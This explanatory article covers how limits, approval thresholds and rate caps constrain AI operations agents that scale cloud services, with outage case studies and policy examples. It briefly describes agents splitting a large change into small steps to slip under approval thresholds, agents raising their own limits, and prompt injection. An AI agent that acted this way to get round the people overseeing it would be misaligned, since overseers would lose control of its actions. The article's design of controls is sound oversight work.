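# Bounded scaling actions and approval thresholds for AI agents that run computer systems

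## Scaling, operations agents and the three answers to a proposed change

A bounded scaling action is a change to the number of running copies of a computer service that an AI agent may make on its own, within limits people set in advance. An approval threshold is the point past which the agent must stop and wait for a person's decision. Both now matter in practice because companies let language-model systems investigate faults in live services and sometimes repair them. The wrong repair, or one of the wrong size, can bring down a service that was merely slow. Requiring a person to approve every change removes much of that danger, but also most of the speed that made the agent worth having. Setting limits in advance is a compromise in which the agent makes ordinary changes alone, brings unusual ones to a person, and cannot make extreme ones at all.

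### Instances, and why their number changes

A sizeable online service runs as several identical copies, called instances, each on its own server, virtual machine or container. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running containers, calls them replicas. A load balancer distributes incoming requests among the instances. Scaling out means adding instances, and scaling in means removing them. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* calls this horizontal scaling, unlike vertical scaling, which gives more memory or processor time to the instances already running.

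Engineers scale out because too few instances leave requests waiting or failing, and they scale in because idle instances cost money. *What is Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling?*, part of the manual for Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, gives the same reasons. AWS divides its data centres into "availability zones" and spreads a service's instances evenly across them, so a failure in one zone leaves the others working.

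In an invented example, an online shop's checkout service runs in three zones, and each instance can handle 100 requests per second. Demand falls to 500 requests per second at night and climbs to 1,500 at the evening peak. In the afternoon, demand is 700 and the service has 12 instances, four to a zone, so each runs at a little under 60 percent of capacity. If a zone failed, the remaining eight instances could still carry 800 requests per second. The evening peak needs at least 15 instances, so a person or a program has to scale the service out before then.

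### From autoscalers to operations agents

For many services that something is an autoscaler, a program that sets the instance count from a measurement by a fixed rule. AWS's *Dynamic scaling for Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling* compares the commonest sort to a thermostat: an engineer picks a target and the program holds it. The Kubernetes autoscaler runs every 15 seconds by default. It takes a measurement, such as average processor use, and computes

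desired count = current count × (measured value ÷ target value), rounded up.

Suppose the target is the load that each checkout instance carries in the afternoon, about 58 requests per second. If demand doubled to 1,400, each instance would handle about 117, the ratio would be 2, and the rule would give a count of 24 instances. When the ratio is within 10 percent of 1, the autoscaler leaves the count alone. Engineers also set a minimum and a maximum count. In an AWS example, the minimum is four instances and the maximum is twelve, and the count stays between them whatever the scaling rule computes. The pre-approved range, the set of changes an agent may make without asking, developed partly from such limits.

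Autoscalers sometimes go wrong. For example, a faulty release that makes requests fail early may lower processor use, and the scaling rule will then remove instances during the outage. But an engineer can work out this kind of error by reasoning through the rule, because the same inputs always give the same instance count and the autoscaler changes nothing else.

An operations agent is a language-model system that diagnoses faults in running services and proposes or makes changes to them. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes Google's operations agent, AI Operator. (SRE is site reliability engineering, Google's name for the work of keeping services up.) AI Operator starts from an alert, runs several investigations in parallel, and forms and tests hypotheses about the cause. It then selects a repair, such as diverting traffic or adding capacity, and waits a set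 time. If the alert has not cleared, it investigates again and works out a different repair.

In an example from AWS, its DevOps Agent took four minutes to trace a burst of server errors to a database that was throttling writes, and the throttling to a recent code release. The agent then suggested either adding database capacity or undoing the release, a choice an autoscaler doesn't make.

An agent with a wider choice of actions can go wrong in more ways. It may misdiagnose the fault. Papapanagiotou and colleagues show a run in which AI Operator got the root cause wrong and failed to fix the fault. In the checkout service, an agent that mistook errors from a bad release for a sign of overload would add instances that all ran the same bad release.

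An agent may also diagnose a problem correctly but carry out the fix incorrectly. Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, had four agents create, alter and monitor virtual machines on Microsoft's cloud. Among the agents that wrote code or commands, many failures came from a wrong setting on a resource or from commands in an invalid order. The agent that clicked through the web console often got stuck repeating failed actions. The agents ran on GPT-4-generation models, so their success rates are out of date, but their mistakes are still a fair list of the kinds of error a limit has to contain.

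Agents also face a risk that autoscalers do not, because agents read text. Google's engineers include prompt injection among their concerns, in which an attacker plants words in the material an agent reads and the agent may follow them as instructions.

### Allow, ask, refuse

When an agent proposes a new instance count, a component called the enforcement point checks the change against the limits before it takes effect. It can give one of three answers: allow the change without human review beforehand, hold it and ask a person, or refuse it. The answers for the checkout service are as follows.

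| Count the agent proposes | Answer | What that many instances can carry |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | Refuse | 400 requests per second at most, less than the night's demand |
| 5 to 7 | Ask a person | 500 to 700 |
| 8 to 24 | Allow | 800 to 2,400 |
| 25 to 40 | Ask a person | 2,500 to 4,000 |
| 41 or more | Refuse | 4,100 or more |

The pre-approved range has a floor of 8 instances and a ceiling of 24, which the shop's engineers set from the day's lowest and highest demand, with a margin for trouble. The approval thresholds are at the edges of this range. The hard limits are 5 and 40. The enforcement point refuses any change beyond them, even if a person approves it through the agent, because a tired engineer might approve whatever the agent proposes. An engineer who needs 50 instances has to set them up with other tools.

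The answer depends on how many instances would be running after the change. With 12 running in the afternoon, a proposal to run 18 is allowed immediately, a proposal to run 30 waits for a person's approval, and a proposal to run 60 is rejected. The size of the step has separate limits. An answer of "allow" doesn't mean that the change is a good one. If the allowed range stays the same all day, the agent could scale to eight instances at the evening peak, when they could carry only 800 of the 1,500 requests per second.

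The range of 8 to 24 also covers only the count. It doesn't apply if the agent proposes to undo a release, so the engineers need a different rule for that.

### The standard change

The practice of approving a type of change once, rather than approving each change separately, is much older than operations agents. ITIL, a widely used framework for managing IT services, divides changes into standard, normal and emergency ones. Continuous Delivery (2010), a site on software release practice, explains the difference between the first two. A normal change starts with a written request, which people assess and then authorise or reject; a change advisory board can do this for low-risk changes. A standard change is low-risk and authorised in advance, though the organisation still records it. One of ITIL's examples of a standard change is a "routine application change to handle seasonal variation",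 which is similar to scaling a shop's systems for December.

AWS's *Change enablement in the cloud* lists what makes a change standard: a defined event triggers it, the actions are documented and proven, people have authorized it in advance, and the risk is usually low. Under the traditional rules, even adding a server required a change record, and in the worst case the business suffered while the request for capacity went through the process. Autoscaling removed the need for that record. AWS advises putting the group of servers and its settings under change control, but not the individual servers that autoscaling adds and removes.

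An agent's scaling action fits that description only in part. The result is familiar, since 18 instances is an ordinary size for the checkout service. But nobody has documented or proved the reasoning that led to 18, because the agent produced it a minute ago from whatever logs it read. People who pre-approve 8 to 24 instances are therefore accepting every count in that range, whatever the reasoning behind it. That is a stronger commitment than letting an autoscaler move between the same two numbers, and it makes sense only if the service can run acceptably at every one of those counts.

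### Permissions and approval modes

A range is easily confused with two controls that most companies already have. One is permissions, which determine the resources an agent can reach and the operations it can perform on them. If an agent has permission to set the checkout service's instance count but not to touch the payments database, its permissions keep it out of the database but don't limit the count, so it could set 13 instances, 400, or none.

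The other control is an approval mode, a switch that makes the agent ask before every change or before none. AWS DevOps Agent, which an engineer tested in August 2026 for Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, combines permissions and an approval mode but has no range. The permissions of the agent's role limited what it could do, it could carry out only operations on a supported list, and an operator had to approve each write operation. This set-up is cautious, but a rise from 12 instances to 13 would reach the operator as the same sort of request as a rise from 12 to 400, and a person who has approved thirty small requests may not read the next one very closely.

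AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* distinguishes Scope 2, in which a person must approve every change, from Scope 3, in which the agent acts alone within bounds that people set beforehand. Google's AI Operator combines the two arrangements, waiting for an engineer to accept critical operations but repairing minor incidents by itself. A scaling range makes the same kind of distinction by number, so the same agent with the same permission on the same service gets a different answer for a proposed value of 18 than for 30.

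### Trim, reject or ask

Suppose the agent proposes 30 instances for the checkout service, six above the ceiling. The enforcement point could trim the proposal to 24, reject it and leave the service at 12, or pass it to a person.

An autoscaler reduces a change that would take a group past its minimum or maximum size. In AWS's worked example, a group has two instances, a maximum of three, and a rule that adds three, so the autoscaler adds only one. Likewise, a group of three with a minimum of two loses only one instance when the rule would remove two. AWS's *How do I troubleshoot scaling issues* warns that a group that has reached its minimum or maximum shows no error message in its activity history. Kubernetes does report the limit, through a status called ScalingLimited, which Alibaba Cloud's help pages explain as marking a count that the minimum or maximum has capped.

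Trimming is mostly harmless for an autoscaler, because the rule runs again a few seconds later on a fresh measurement and nothing else depends on the number it computed. An agent, however, often has a plan with further steps. If the next step is to send the checkout service traffic from a failing neighbour, the plan requires capacity for 3,000 requests per second, but 24 instances supply only 2,400. Raising a proposal to the minimum seems even worse. An agent that proposes three instances in the afternoon has almost certainly misread something, and raising its proposal to the floor of 8 would still remove four healthy instances because of that mistake.

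Rejection avoids both problems, because nothing changes and the agent gets an error to work from. Kubernetes can enforce limits this way through admission policies, which are rules that test a request before the system accepts it. The sample rule in Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* permits at most five replicas, and a request that breaks it fails with a message containing the condition it broke. Kubernetes' *Explore Validating and Mutating Admission Policies* similarly requires at least two replicas. However, rejection blocks necessary changes as well as foolish ones. If a sale has tripled the evening's traffic, 30 instances may be too few, and an agent that can only try again with a smaller number will stop at 24 while customers are unable to pay.

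Only passing the proposal to a person lets the answer depend on why the agent proposed 30. Google's system handles risk in general this way. When its safety layer finds an elevated risk score or an abnormal state in production, it holds an action that the agent could otherwise have taken alone and sends an approval request to an engineer. The drawback is delay, during which the checkout service still has 12 instances. To limit the effect of the delay, the agent can set 24 at once, which it may do without approval, and ask a person about the other six. This is reasonable for scaling out if the agent's plan accounts for the smaller number, but it makes little sense for scaling in, because removing instances is seldom urgent.

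According to AWS's *Set scaling limits for your Auto Scaling group*, a group's minimum and maximum apply to manual changes as well as automatic ones. But if someone enters a count above the maximum in Amazon's console, the console raises the maximum to fit, as AWS's *Manual scaling for Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling* explains. This saves a step for the engineer who owns the service, but the maximum would not limit an agent that could raise it the same way.

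## Minimum and maximum instance counts

A minimum instance count prevents an autoscaler, an agent or an engineer from removing so many instances that the rest cannot carry the traffic. A maximum prevents them from adding so many that the service runs up a large bill, overloads the databases behind it, or exhausts the company's quota, the number of machines its cloud provider lets it run. According to Google's *Managing Load*, scaling up is more important and less risky than scaling down, because a service that fails to grow may drop traffic. The minimum is therefore the more urgent limit, although a maximum that is too low can leave a service just as short of capacity.

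### The autoscaler's rule with limits

The Kubernetes autoscaler multiplies the current instance count by the measured value, divides by the target and rounds up. It then adjusts any result outside the minimum and maximum to the nearest limit. For example, the checkout service might have 12 instances, a processor target of 60 percent, and an autoscaler minimum and maximum that match the pre-approved range of 8 to 24.

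| Processor reading | Computed count | Count the autoscaler sets | Answer if an agent proposed the computed count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12 × 90 ÷ 60 = 18 | 18 | Allow |
| 6% (faulty) | 12 × 6 ÷ 60 = 1.2, rounded up to 2 | 8 | Refuse |
| 180% | 12 × 180 ÷ 60 = 36 | 24 | Ask a person |

At 90 percent the rule works as intended, because the same load spread over 18 instances brings processor use back to 60 percent.

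The reading of 6 percent comes from a monitoring fault. Without a floor, it would cause an outage, because two instances could carry only 200 of the afternoon's 700 requests per second. The floor of eight instances keeps capacity at 800, so the shop stays open. But it has lost its safety margin, since a zone failure that took out three of the eight would leave capacity for only 500.

Kubernetes separately protects against missing readings. When the autoscaler is about to remove instances, it assumes that any instance without a reading is running exactly at the target. If eleven of the twelve checkout instances sent no reading and the twelfth reported 6 percent, the average would be 55.5 percent, close enough to the 60 percent target that the autoscaler would do nothing. It doesn't correct wrong readings this way. By default, it delays removals for five minutes, and if a wrong reading lasts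 longer than that, the service depends on the minimum instance count to limit the removals.

A reading can reach 180 percent because Kubernetes measures processor use against the amount an instance has requested, and an instance can use more than that. In an example from Kubernetes' *HorizontalPodAutoscaler Walkthrough*, a single instance ran at 305 percent against a target of 50, and the autoscaler raised the count to seven. With the checkout service held at 24 instances, each would run at 90 percent, so the autoscaler would compute 36 again on its next pass and reduce that to 24 again. The rule doesn't distinguish between a reading caused by customers and one caused by a bug, but if an agent proposed 36, a person could find out which it was.

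### When more instances don't help

Adding instances normally lowers the average load, which stops the autoscaler from adding more. In an example from Google, a bug in a new release makes servers use processor time without doing any work, so each new instance is as busy as the old ones. If such a bug held every checkout instance at 90 percent, an autoscaler with no maximum would go from 12 instances to 18, then 27, 41, 62 and 93, and so on until it used up the quota. Other services often share that quota and might then be unable to grow. A maximum of 24 would stop the growth at the second step.

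In another of Google's examples, a system that the service depends on is failing, and requests get stuck waiting for it. The stuck requests use up resources, so the autoscaler adds instances. These send more traffic to the failing system, which may stop it from recovering.

In 2012, users' votes on the discussion site Reddit began to wait hours for processing. Its engineers added more vote processors, and the delays got worse. Williams explains in *The Evolution of Reddit.com's Architecture* that the processors were all waiting for locks, which allow only one process at a time to change a list, so the new ones just joined the wait. The engineers fixed the problem by dividing the votes among separate queues, with the same total number of processors. An agent that can only add instances cannot make that repair, but a maximum instance count at least limits how many it can add when adding them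 is the wrong fix.

### The Amazon S3 outage of 2017

On 28 February 2017, AWS engineers were investigating a slow billing process in S3, the company's file-storage service. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, an engineer ran a command at 9:37 a.m. Pacific time to remove a small number of servers from a subsystem that billing used. One of the inputs was wrong, and the command removed more servers than the engineer intended.

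Those servers supported two other subsystems. One was the index, which holds the location of every object in the region, so S3 needs it for every request to read, list, store or delete. The other allocates space for new objects and cannot work without the index. Both had lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart. S3 began to serve reads and deletions again at 12:26 p.m. and was back to normal at 1:54 p.m., four hours and 17 minutes after the command.

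The engineer had authority to run the command and was following an established playbook, so neither permissions nor prior approval of the procedure prevented the mistake. A wrong value in an otherwise valid command, such as this one, was also among the common errors of the agents that Yang and colleagues tested.

AWS had designed these subsystems to lose significant capacity with little effect on customers, and had removed servers routinely since S3 began. But once too many servers were removed, putting them back was not enough, and the subsystems needed a full restart. AWS had not fully restarted either one in its larger regions for many years. S3 had grown enormously in that time, and the restart and its safety checks took longer than expected. The outage also stopped customers from launching new virtual machines in the region, which many would have done to replace their own lost capacity.

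AWS afterwards changed the tool to remove capacity more slowly and to block removals that would take any subsystem below its minimum required capacity. Checking every subsystem matters because the engineer was targeting the billing subsystem, and a floor on that alone would not have protected the index. Likewise, if an agent removes machines that the checkout service shares with another service, the enforcement point has to check the floors of both.

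### Reddit and Slack: scaling on wrong information

At S3 a person gave the wrong instruction. At Reddit and Slack, automatic scaling followed its rules correctly on misleading information.

In August 2016, Reddit was moving its servers to a new network at Amazon. Each server ran a small program that registered it with ZooKeeper, a system for keeping shared records, and the autoscaler treated any server missing from those records as unhealthy. ZooKeeper moved last. As Williams recounts, engineers started a new ZooKeeper cluster, stopped the autoscaler and began switching the servers to the new cluster. About a third of the way through, a tool called Puppet, which checks machines' settings every half hour, restarted the autoscaler. The autoscaler was still reading the old records, which no longer listed the switched servers, so it terminated them.

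In *Reddit's Architecture*, Williams (2017) puts the loss at hundreds of servers, and in the talk, at about a third of the total. The Register (2016) reported that the site was down for over an hour on 11 August and that the servers took about three hours to return to normal.

An ordinary minimum would probably not have helped Reddit, because the autoscaler was terminating servers to replace them, so its target count never fell. A floor on the number of running servers, checked before each termination, would have helped only if it was higher than two-thirds of the total. The checkout service's floor of 8 would still allow it to lose a third of its 12 instances.

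Replacing all the servers did not restore the site. The autoscaler also managed Reddit's cache servers, which hold frequently used data in memory, and the new ones started empty. Requests that the caches would have answered went to the databases and overwhelmed them, and engineers had to refill the caches gently. Williams concluded that servers that hold data should not share scaling tools with servers that don't. Reddit's next autoscaler will not act on too many servers at once, which limits the size of a change as well as the number of servers left after it.

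Automatically replacing unhealthy instances can leave a service with none. GitLab's *Gitter Down (Redis backup fail -> DDOS)* describes a May 2018 outage at Gitter, a chat service. A fault disconnected many users, whose software all tried to reconnect at once. Some overloaded instances failed their health checks, and the autoscaling group terminated them to make way for new ones. But nobody had tested the setup scripts for new instances in more than nine months, and the scripts failed. The remaining instances took on more load and failed in turn, until none was left. A minimum only sets how many instances a group tries to run, so it could not keep the service up when new instances could not be set up. Once few instances remained, a rule against terminating any that still answered some requests would probably have kept part of the service up.

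Slack's outage began on 4 January 2021, the first working Monday of the year, when part of the Amazon network connecting its systems became overloaded and dropped data. Slack later explained that its web servers scaled on two measurements, processor use and the share of worker threads in use, with each thread handling one request at a time. Threads were spending longer waiting for replies from other systems, which takes little processor time, so processor use fell and the autoscaler removed servers from a service that was already in trouble. This also cut off engineers who had logged in to those servers to investigate. Soon afterwards the share of busy threads rose, and the autoscaler tried to add 1,200 servers between 7:01 and 7:15 a.m.

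A minimum instance count would have helped Slack a little, though it would not have repaired the network. A minimum close to the number of servers needed on a normal working day would have prevented the removals, much as the engineers did by hand when they disabled scale-in. But the removals were moderate in size, so the server count might never have fallen to a minimum set low enough for the holidays.

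The maximum also caused a problem, because broken servers counted towards it. The program that configures new servers was running over the same bad network and hit two resource limits, so most of the new servers never began to serve. Slack had set the group's maximum at a multiple of its normal peak requirement, but the group still reached it while short of working servers. Some engineers had to spend their time removing the broken ones. If 16 of the checkout service's 24 instances failed to start in this way, the other 8 would be doing all the work and the autoscaler could not add any more.

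It therefore makes sense to count instances differently for each limit. The maximum should apply to all existing instances, since broken ones still cost money and use up quota. The minimum should apply only to instances that are answering requests, preferably as reported by the load balancer and not by the program that would remove them. At Reddit, the autoscaler's own records showed the servers it terminated as already lost.

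### When an autoscaler owns the count

Many services already have an autoscaler when a company introduces an agent, so two programs end up setting the instance count. On Kubernetes, the autoscaler manages the count, so an agent's edit doesn't last. Suppose the agent expects a surge and sets the checkout service to 18 instances in the afternoon. With existing traffic spread over 18 instances, average processor use is 40 percent. The autoscaler's target is 60 percent, so it computes 18 × 40 ÷ 60 = 12 and removes the six extra instances within minutes.

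Setting the instance count to 0 is the worst edit, and the only one that lasts. It switches the Kubernetes autoscaler off, even if the autoscaler's minimum is higher, and the autoscaler stays off until someone changes the count or the minimum. The autoscaler's minimum of 8 therefore doesn't protect against an agent that proposes 0, so the hard limit of 5 still has to apply to the count itself.

An agent can also change the count by accident. If a service's configuration file specifies a number of instances, applying the file for any reason resets the service to that number. Kubernetes advises deleting that line when an autoscaler is in use, but the default count is 1, so a careless deletion can shut down all but one instance.

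To keep 18 instances running, the agent has to raise the autoscaler's minimum to 18. It effectively controls the service through the autoscaler's settings, so the limits have to cover those too. Existing tools can do this. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling identity-based policy examples* includes a policy that allows updates to a scaling group only if the new minimum is at least 1 and the new maximum is at most 10. Open Policy Agent's *Horizontal Pod Autoscaler* is a ready-made rule for Kubernetes that rejects an autoscaler with settings outside an allowed range. In its example, the range is 3 to 6, so an autoscaler with a minimum of 2 and a maximum of 7 is rejected.

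An agent could cause a shortage even with both settings between 8 and 24. If it lowered the maximum to 10 in the afternoon, the autoscaler would immediately remove two instances and then be unable to go above 10 instances in the evening, when the service needs at least 15. The AWS sample has the same gap, because it would accept a maximum of 1. Open Policy Agent's rule can also require a certain difference between the minimum and the maximum. This prevents an agent from freezing the count by making them equal, but a required difference of 2 would still allow a minimum of 8 and a maximum of 10.

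A simpler arrangement for the checkout service is to let the agent set only the minimum, between 8 and 24, and to send any change of the maximum to a person. The agent can then add capacity before a surge and release it afterwards, and the autoscaler can still go up to 24. The agent can no longer force instances out, but that is seldom urgent. The enforcement point would refuse a proposed minimum of 2, even though the change would remove nothing that day, because the next faulty reading of 6 percent would reduce the service to two instances. The remaining risk is mostly waste, since the shop pays for 24 instances all night if the agent raises the minimum to 24 and does not lower it afterwards.

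The target for processor utilization also needs a limit. Raising it from 60 to 90 percent would reduce 12 instances to 8 without changing the minimum or maximum.

### Demand above the ceiling

Suppose a sale brings the checkout service 3,000 requests per second. The autoscaler is capped at 24 instances, which can handle 2,400 requests per second, so the other 600 wait or fail. If they wait, the queue reaches 36,000 requests after a minute, and a new request takes 15 seconds to reach the front. Customers who give up and try again add to the load.

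A common defence is load shedding, in which a server quickly refuses some requests so it can answer the rest. A service can also do less for each request. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* gives the example of Google Search, which searches a smaller part of its index when overloaded. The shop could perhaps stop showing product suggestions at checkout and still take payments.

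Load shedding, however, makes processor use a misleading measure of demand. Google describes a fictional dress shop whose servers refused new requests once processor use reached a cap. As traffic rose, the servers refused more of it and processor use stayed the same, so the load balancer treated the overloaded region as unusually efficient and sent it more traffic. If the checkout instances shed load at 80 percent processor use, the autoscaler's rule gives 24 × 80 ÷ 60 = 32 instances whether customers send 3,000 or 6,000 requests per second. An agent that asks a person for more capacity should calculate the number of instances from all incoming requests, including the refused ones.

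How quickly the person has to answer depends on whether customers are suffering. GitLab's *HPAScaleCapability*, a set of instructions for engineers whose autoscaler has reached its maximum, rates the problem as less severe while response times and error rates are healthy, because there is time to raise the maximum. The severity goes up if response times or error rates are unhealthy. The instructions tell engineers to check that the cluster has room for more instances before they raise the maximum, since a higher maximum adds nothing without machines to run them on. At three times the normal evening peak, or 4,500 requests per second, the checkout service would need 45 instances. That exceeds the hard limit of 40, so a person could not approve it through the agent.

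AWS also has an autoscaler that can raise its own maximum. This autoscaler, called predictive scaling, forecasts demand and launches instances ahead of time. By default it cannot take a group above its maximum, but AWS's *PredictiveScalingConfiguration* describes a setting that raises the maximum to the forecast plus a buffer. In AWS's example, the maximum is 40, the forecast is 50 and the buffer is 10 percent, so the new maximum is 55. The buffer can be as large as 100 percent, which would set the maximum at twice the forecast. AWS offers the same setting for ECS, its container service.

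AWS urges caution with this setting, because the maximum stays raised until someone lowers it. If a forecast of 30 instances for a sale raised the checkout service's maximum to 33, it would still be 33 the following week, and a processor bug could then drive the count to 33 instead of 24. If the enforcement point took its ceiling from the autoscaler's settings, the agent could also set any count from 25 to 33 without asking, even though nobody had approved those counts. The shop's engineers should store the pre-approved range separately and leave the setting off. The forecast comes before the demand, so there is usually time to ask a person to approve 30 instances for the day of the sale.

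## Limits on step size, speed and running totals

A series of changes can cause an outage even if each one stays inside the pre-approved range. Suppose the agent, rather than an autoscaler, sets the instance count for the checkout service. At the evening peak the service has 23 instances, enough to carry 1,500 requests per second even if a zone fails. Then the payment provider slows down. Processor use falls while requests wait for a reply, and the agent, like Slack's autoscaler in 2021, treats the service as oversized. It removes three instances. Processor use stays low, so it keeps removing three at a time.

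| Removal | Instances left | Requests per second they can carry | Removed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2,000 | 3 |
| 2 | 17 | 1,700 | 6 |
| 3 | 14 | 1,400 | 9 |
| 4 | 11 | 1,100 | 12 |
| 5 | 8 | 800 | 15 |

All five counts are between 8 and 24, so the range allows every removal. After the third removal, the service can no longer handle the evening's traffic, and after the fifth, almost half of the requests wait or fail.

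Now suppose the engineers add a cap of four net removals (removals minus additions) an hour. The first removal uses three of the four. The second would bring the total to six, so the enforcement point holds it for a person to review. The service still has 20 instances, which is plenty, so the person has time to find out why processor use fell.

### Step limits, rate limits, cool-downs and cumulative limits

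A step limit caps the size of a single change. With a limit of three removals per step, an agent that misread a graph could not cut 23 instances to 8 in one step. The limit helps prevent a single large mistake, such as the mistyped command at Amazon S3, but it would allow all five removals in the table.

A rate limit caps how much or how often something may change within a set time, for example 10 percent of the instances per minute or two scaling changes every ten minutes. A cool-down is a required wait between changes. With a ten-minute cool-down on the checkout service, the five removals would take at least 40 minutes, and the one that leaves too few instances would come at least 20 minutes after the first. The wait also gives each change time to show up in the measurements. An agent that acts again sooner may be reacting to the state of the service before its last change.

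A cumulative limit caps the running total of several changes, each of which may be allowed on its own. The cap of four net removals an hour is both a cumulative limit and a rate limit, because it applies to the total over the last hour. It makes a step limit of four or more unnecessary, because removing five at once would already break the cap.

If the enforcement point reset the total on the hour, an agent could remove four instances at 7:59 and four more at 8:01. A rolling window, which covers the 60 minutes before each proposal, prevents this. Even so, an agent that used its full allowance every hour would go from 23 instances to 19, then 15, then 11, and the service would be short of capacity two hours after the first removal. A lower cap would delay the shortage, but it would also slow the ordinary reduction at night. At four an hour, getting from 23 instances down to 8 already takes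 three hours, during which the shop pays for idle machines. The cap mainly gives someone time to notice a mistake. It applies equally at the evening peak and at midnight, although removing instances is dangerous only at the peak.

Limits on additions should be much looser. Traffic can surge faster than an hourly allowance would let the checkout agent add instances, so the agent may still go from 12 instances straight to 24.

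### Splitting a large change into small ones

A limit on the size of a change gives people a reason to split it. A buyer who needs a manager's approval for any order over $5,000 can buy $12,000 of equipment by placing three $4,000 orders. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026) similarly describes an agent placing a series of orders that are each under the approval threshold, while nothing compares their total with the budget.

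The buyer presumably knows that this evades the rule, but an agent may not intend to evade anything. If it proposes removing nine instances and learns from the error that the step limit is three, an obvious way to finish the task is to remove three instances at a time. Each of those requests is legitimate, so an enforcement point that checks them one at a time will find nothing wrong.

An agent can't get past a floor or a ceiling by splitting a change into smaller steps. If it adds one instance at a time, it still has to stop at the ceiling of 24. It therefore makes sense to limit the resulting count wherever that is enough, and to use running totals only to limit the speed of a change, which the resulting count doesn't show.

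The total should come from the number of instances running, because a tally of explicit removals would miss those that result from a higher processor target. If the total means that a change needs a person's approval, the request should state the total, because "Remove three instances" looks harmless to someone who doesn't know that three have already been removed.

### Net and gross totals

If an agent scales the checkout service from 12 instances to 20 and back to 12, the net change is 0 and the gross change is 16.

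Net totals make mistakes easy to undo, because an agent that removes four instances, notices errors and puts four back has its whole allowance again. But a net cap would also let it add and remove the same instances indefinitely. Each new instance has to start, load its settings and fill its caches, and the failures at Reddit and Gitter happened during these steps. Only a gross total counts this churn. Exceeding a gross limit should hold up removals but not additions, so that an agent that has used up its allowance can still restore capacity.

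A net total can mislead when demand changes within the hour. Suppose the agent adds eight instances to the usual 12 shortly before the evening peak and removes them 45 minutes later. The net change over the hour is zero, so the cap of four allows the removal. But by then the evening's customers have arrived, and 12 instances can handle only 1,200 of their 1,500 requests per second. If the enforcement point measured the fall from the highest count in the past hour, it would record a drop of eight and require a person's approval. This stricter measure would also delay the return to 12 after a false alarm, which would cost the shop a little money.

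### Speed settings in the Kubernetes autoscaler

Kubernetes' Horizontal Pod Autoscaler (HPA) has had adjustable speed limits for some years. Before that, a single cluster-wide setting controlled how fast services scaled in, and fixed constants controlled how fast they scaled out. *Configurable scale up/down velocity for HPA* (2019), the design proposal for the change, points out that services have different needs, and that one handling business-critical web traffic should scale out as fast as possible and scale in very slowly, in case there is another spike.

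Engineers can now write separate policies for scaling up and scaling down. Each policy sets the number or percentage of instances that can be added or removed per period. In an example from Kubernetes, the autoscaler may remove up to four instances or 10 percent of them each minute, whichever is more. With 80 instances, it removes 8 in the first step. Ten percent of the remaining 72 is 7.2, which it rounds up to remove another 8. Once there are fewer than 40, it removes four at a time.

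By default, the autoscaler uses whichever policy allows the larger change, which is easy to overlook. An engineer who adds a stricter policy alongside a loose one gets no extra protection unless they also configure the autoscaler to use the smaller change. Small percentage limits can also add up to a large reduction. At 10 percent a minute, the checkout service would go from 23 instances to 20, 18, 16 and 14, and would reach its floor of 8 on the eighth step.

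A separate setting, the stabilisation window, keeps the instance count from jumping up and down with every fluctuation in load. When scaling in, the autoscaler uses the highest count it has computed within the window. The proposal gives an example with 10 instances, a ten-minute window and one calculation a minute. For the first ten minutes the computed counts vary between 8 and 10, and the autoscaler removes nothing because the first count, a 10, is still in the window. In the eleventh minute that count drops out and the highest one left is 9, so the autoscaler removes one instance, even though its latest calculation gave 7. A window for scaling out uses the lowest count instead, so a brief spike doesn't add instances.

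| Direction | Default window | Default speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scale in | 5 minutes | 100 percent of instances every 15 seconds |
| Scale out | None | 4 instances or 100 percent every 15 seconds, whichever is more |

By default, the autoscaler delays removals and then makes them all at once. If the faulty reading of 6 percent lasted longer than the window, the checkout service would go from 12 instances to 8 in one step.

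These settings only partly meet the needs of a service with an operations agent. They slow the autoscaler's own changes, but not those of an agent that sets the count directly. A policy can cover at most half an hour, so engineers cannot enter a cap of four removals an hour and would have to use something like two per half hour. The 2019 design also kept the record of recent changes in memory, so a restart would erase it and the autoscaler could act again immediately. The proposal's justification is that restarts should be rare, but this is less convincing if an agent could cause one.

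### The AWS outage of October 2025

Automatic removals with no limit on their total contributed to a major AWS outage on 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to a software fault the night before, which deleted the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. One after-effect was a long delay before new virtual machines received their network settings.

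AWS's Network Load Balancers rely on a health-checking system that tests servers and removes any that fail. That system began using new machines before their network settings had arrived, so some checks failed on healthy servers. Because the next check often succeeded, the system kept removing capacity and putting it back. The extra work slowed the system and delayed its checks, which triggered an automatic failover between zones that removed more capacity. Customers got connection errors where the remaining servers could not carry the load.

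AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. Pacific time. At 9:36 engineers switched off the automatic failover, which restored all the healthy capacity and ended the connection errors. They switched it back on at 2:09 p.m.

Taking a server out of service when it fails a health check is sensible, but AWS had no adequate limit on how much capacity this rule could remove in total. A limit on the net total might not have helped during the first phase, because each server that returned would have offset one that left. A gross total would have kept rising as servers left and returned.

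AWS said afterwards that it was adding a "velocity control mechanism" to limit the capacity that a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause a failover, but it gave no figures. The reasoning is presumably that if a large share of servers seems to fail at once, the checks are more likely to be wrong than the servers. When the failures are real, the limit keeps some broken servers in use and some requests fail, but that is usually better than losing most of the service to a faulty check.

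### Dogwood's rules for counts and totals

In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language for writing rules about what agents may do. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), it builds on AWS's Cedar language, which evaluates each request separately, so the same request always gets the same answer. Dogwood rules can also take into account what the agent has already done. AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, applies the rules at a gateway between the agent and its tools.

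The gateway records one event when it authorises a request and another when the action completes. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* shows how rules can use these events, using a money-transfer tool as an example.

One rule limits the number of calls by forbidding a transfer if there have been more than three requests in the last five minutes, including the current one. The first three transfers go through, and the gateway refuses a fourth request within the five minutes.

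Another rule, a cool-down, forbids a transfer if an earlier one completed within the last minute. The rule has to check for completed transfers because, if it checked for requests, every transfer would match its own request and the gateway would refuse them all.

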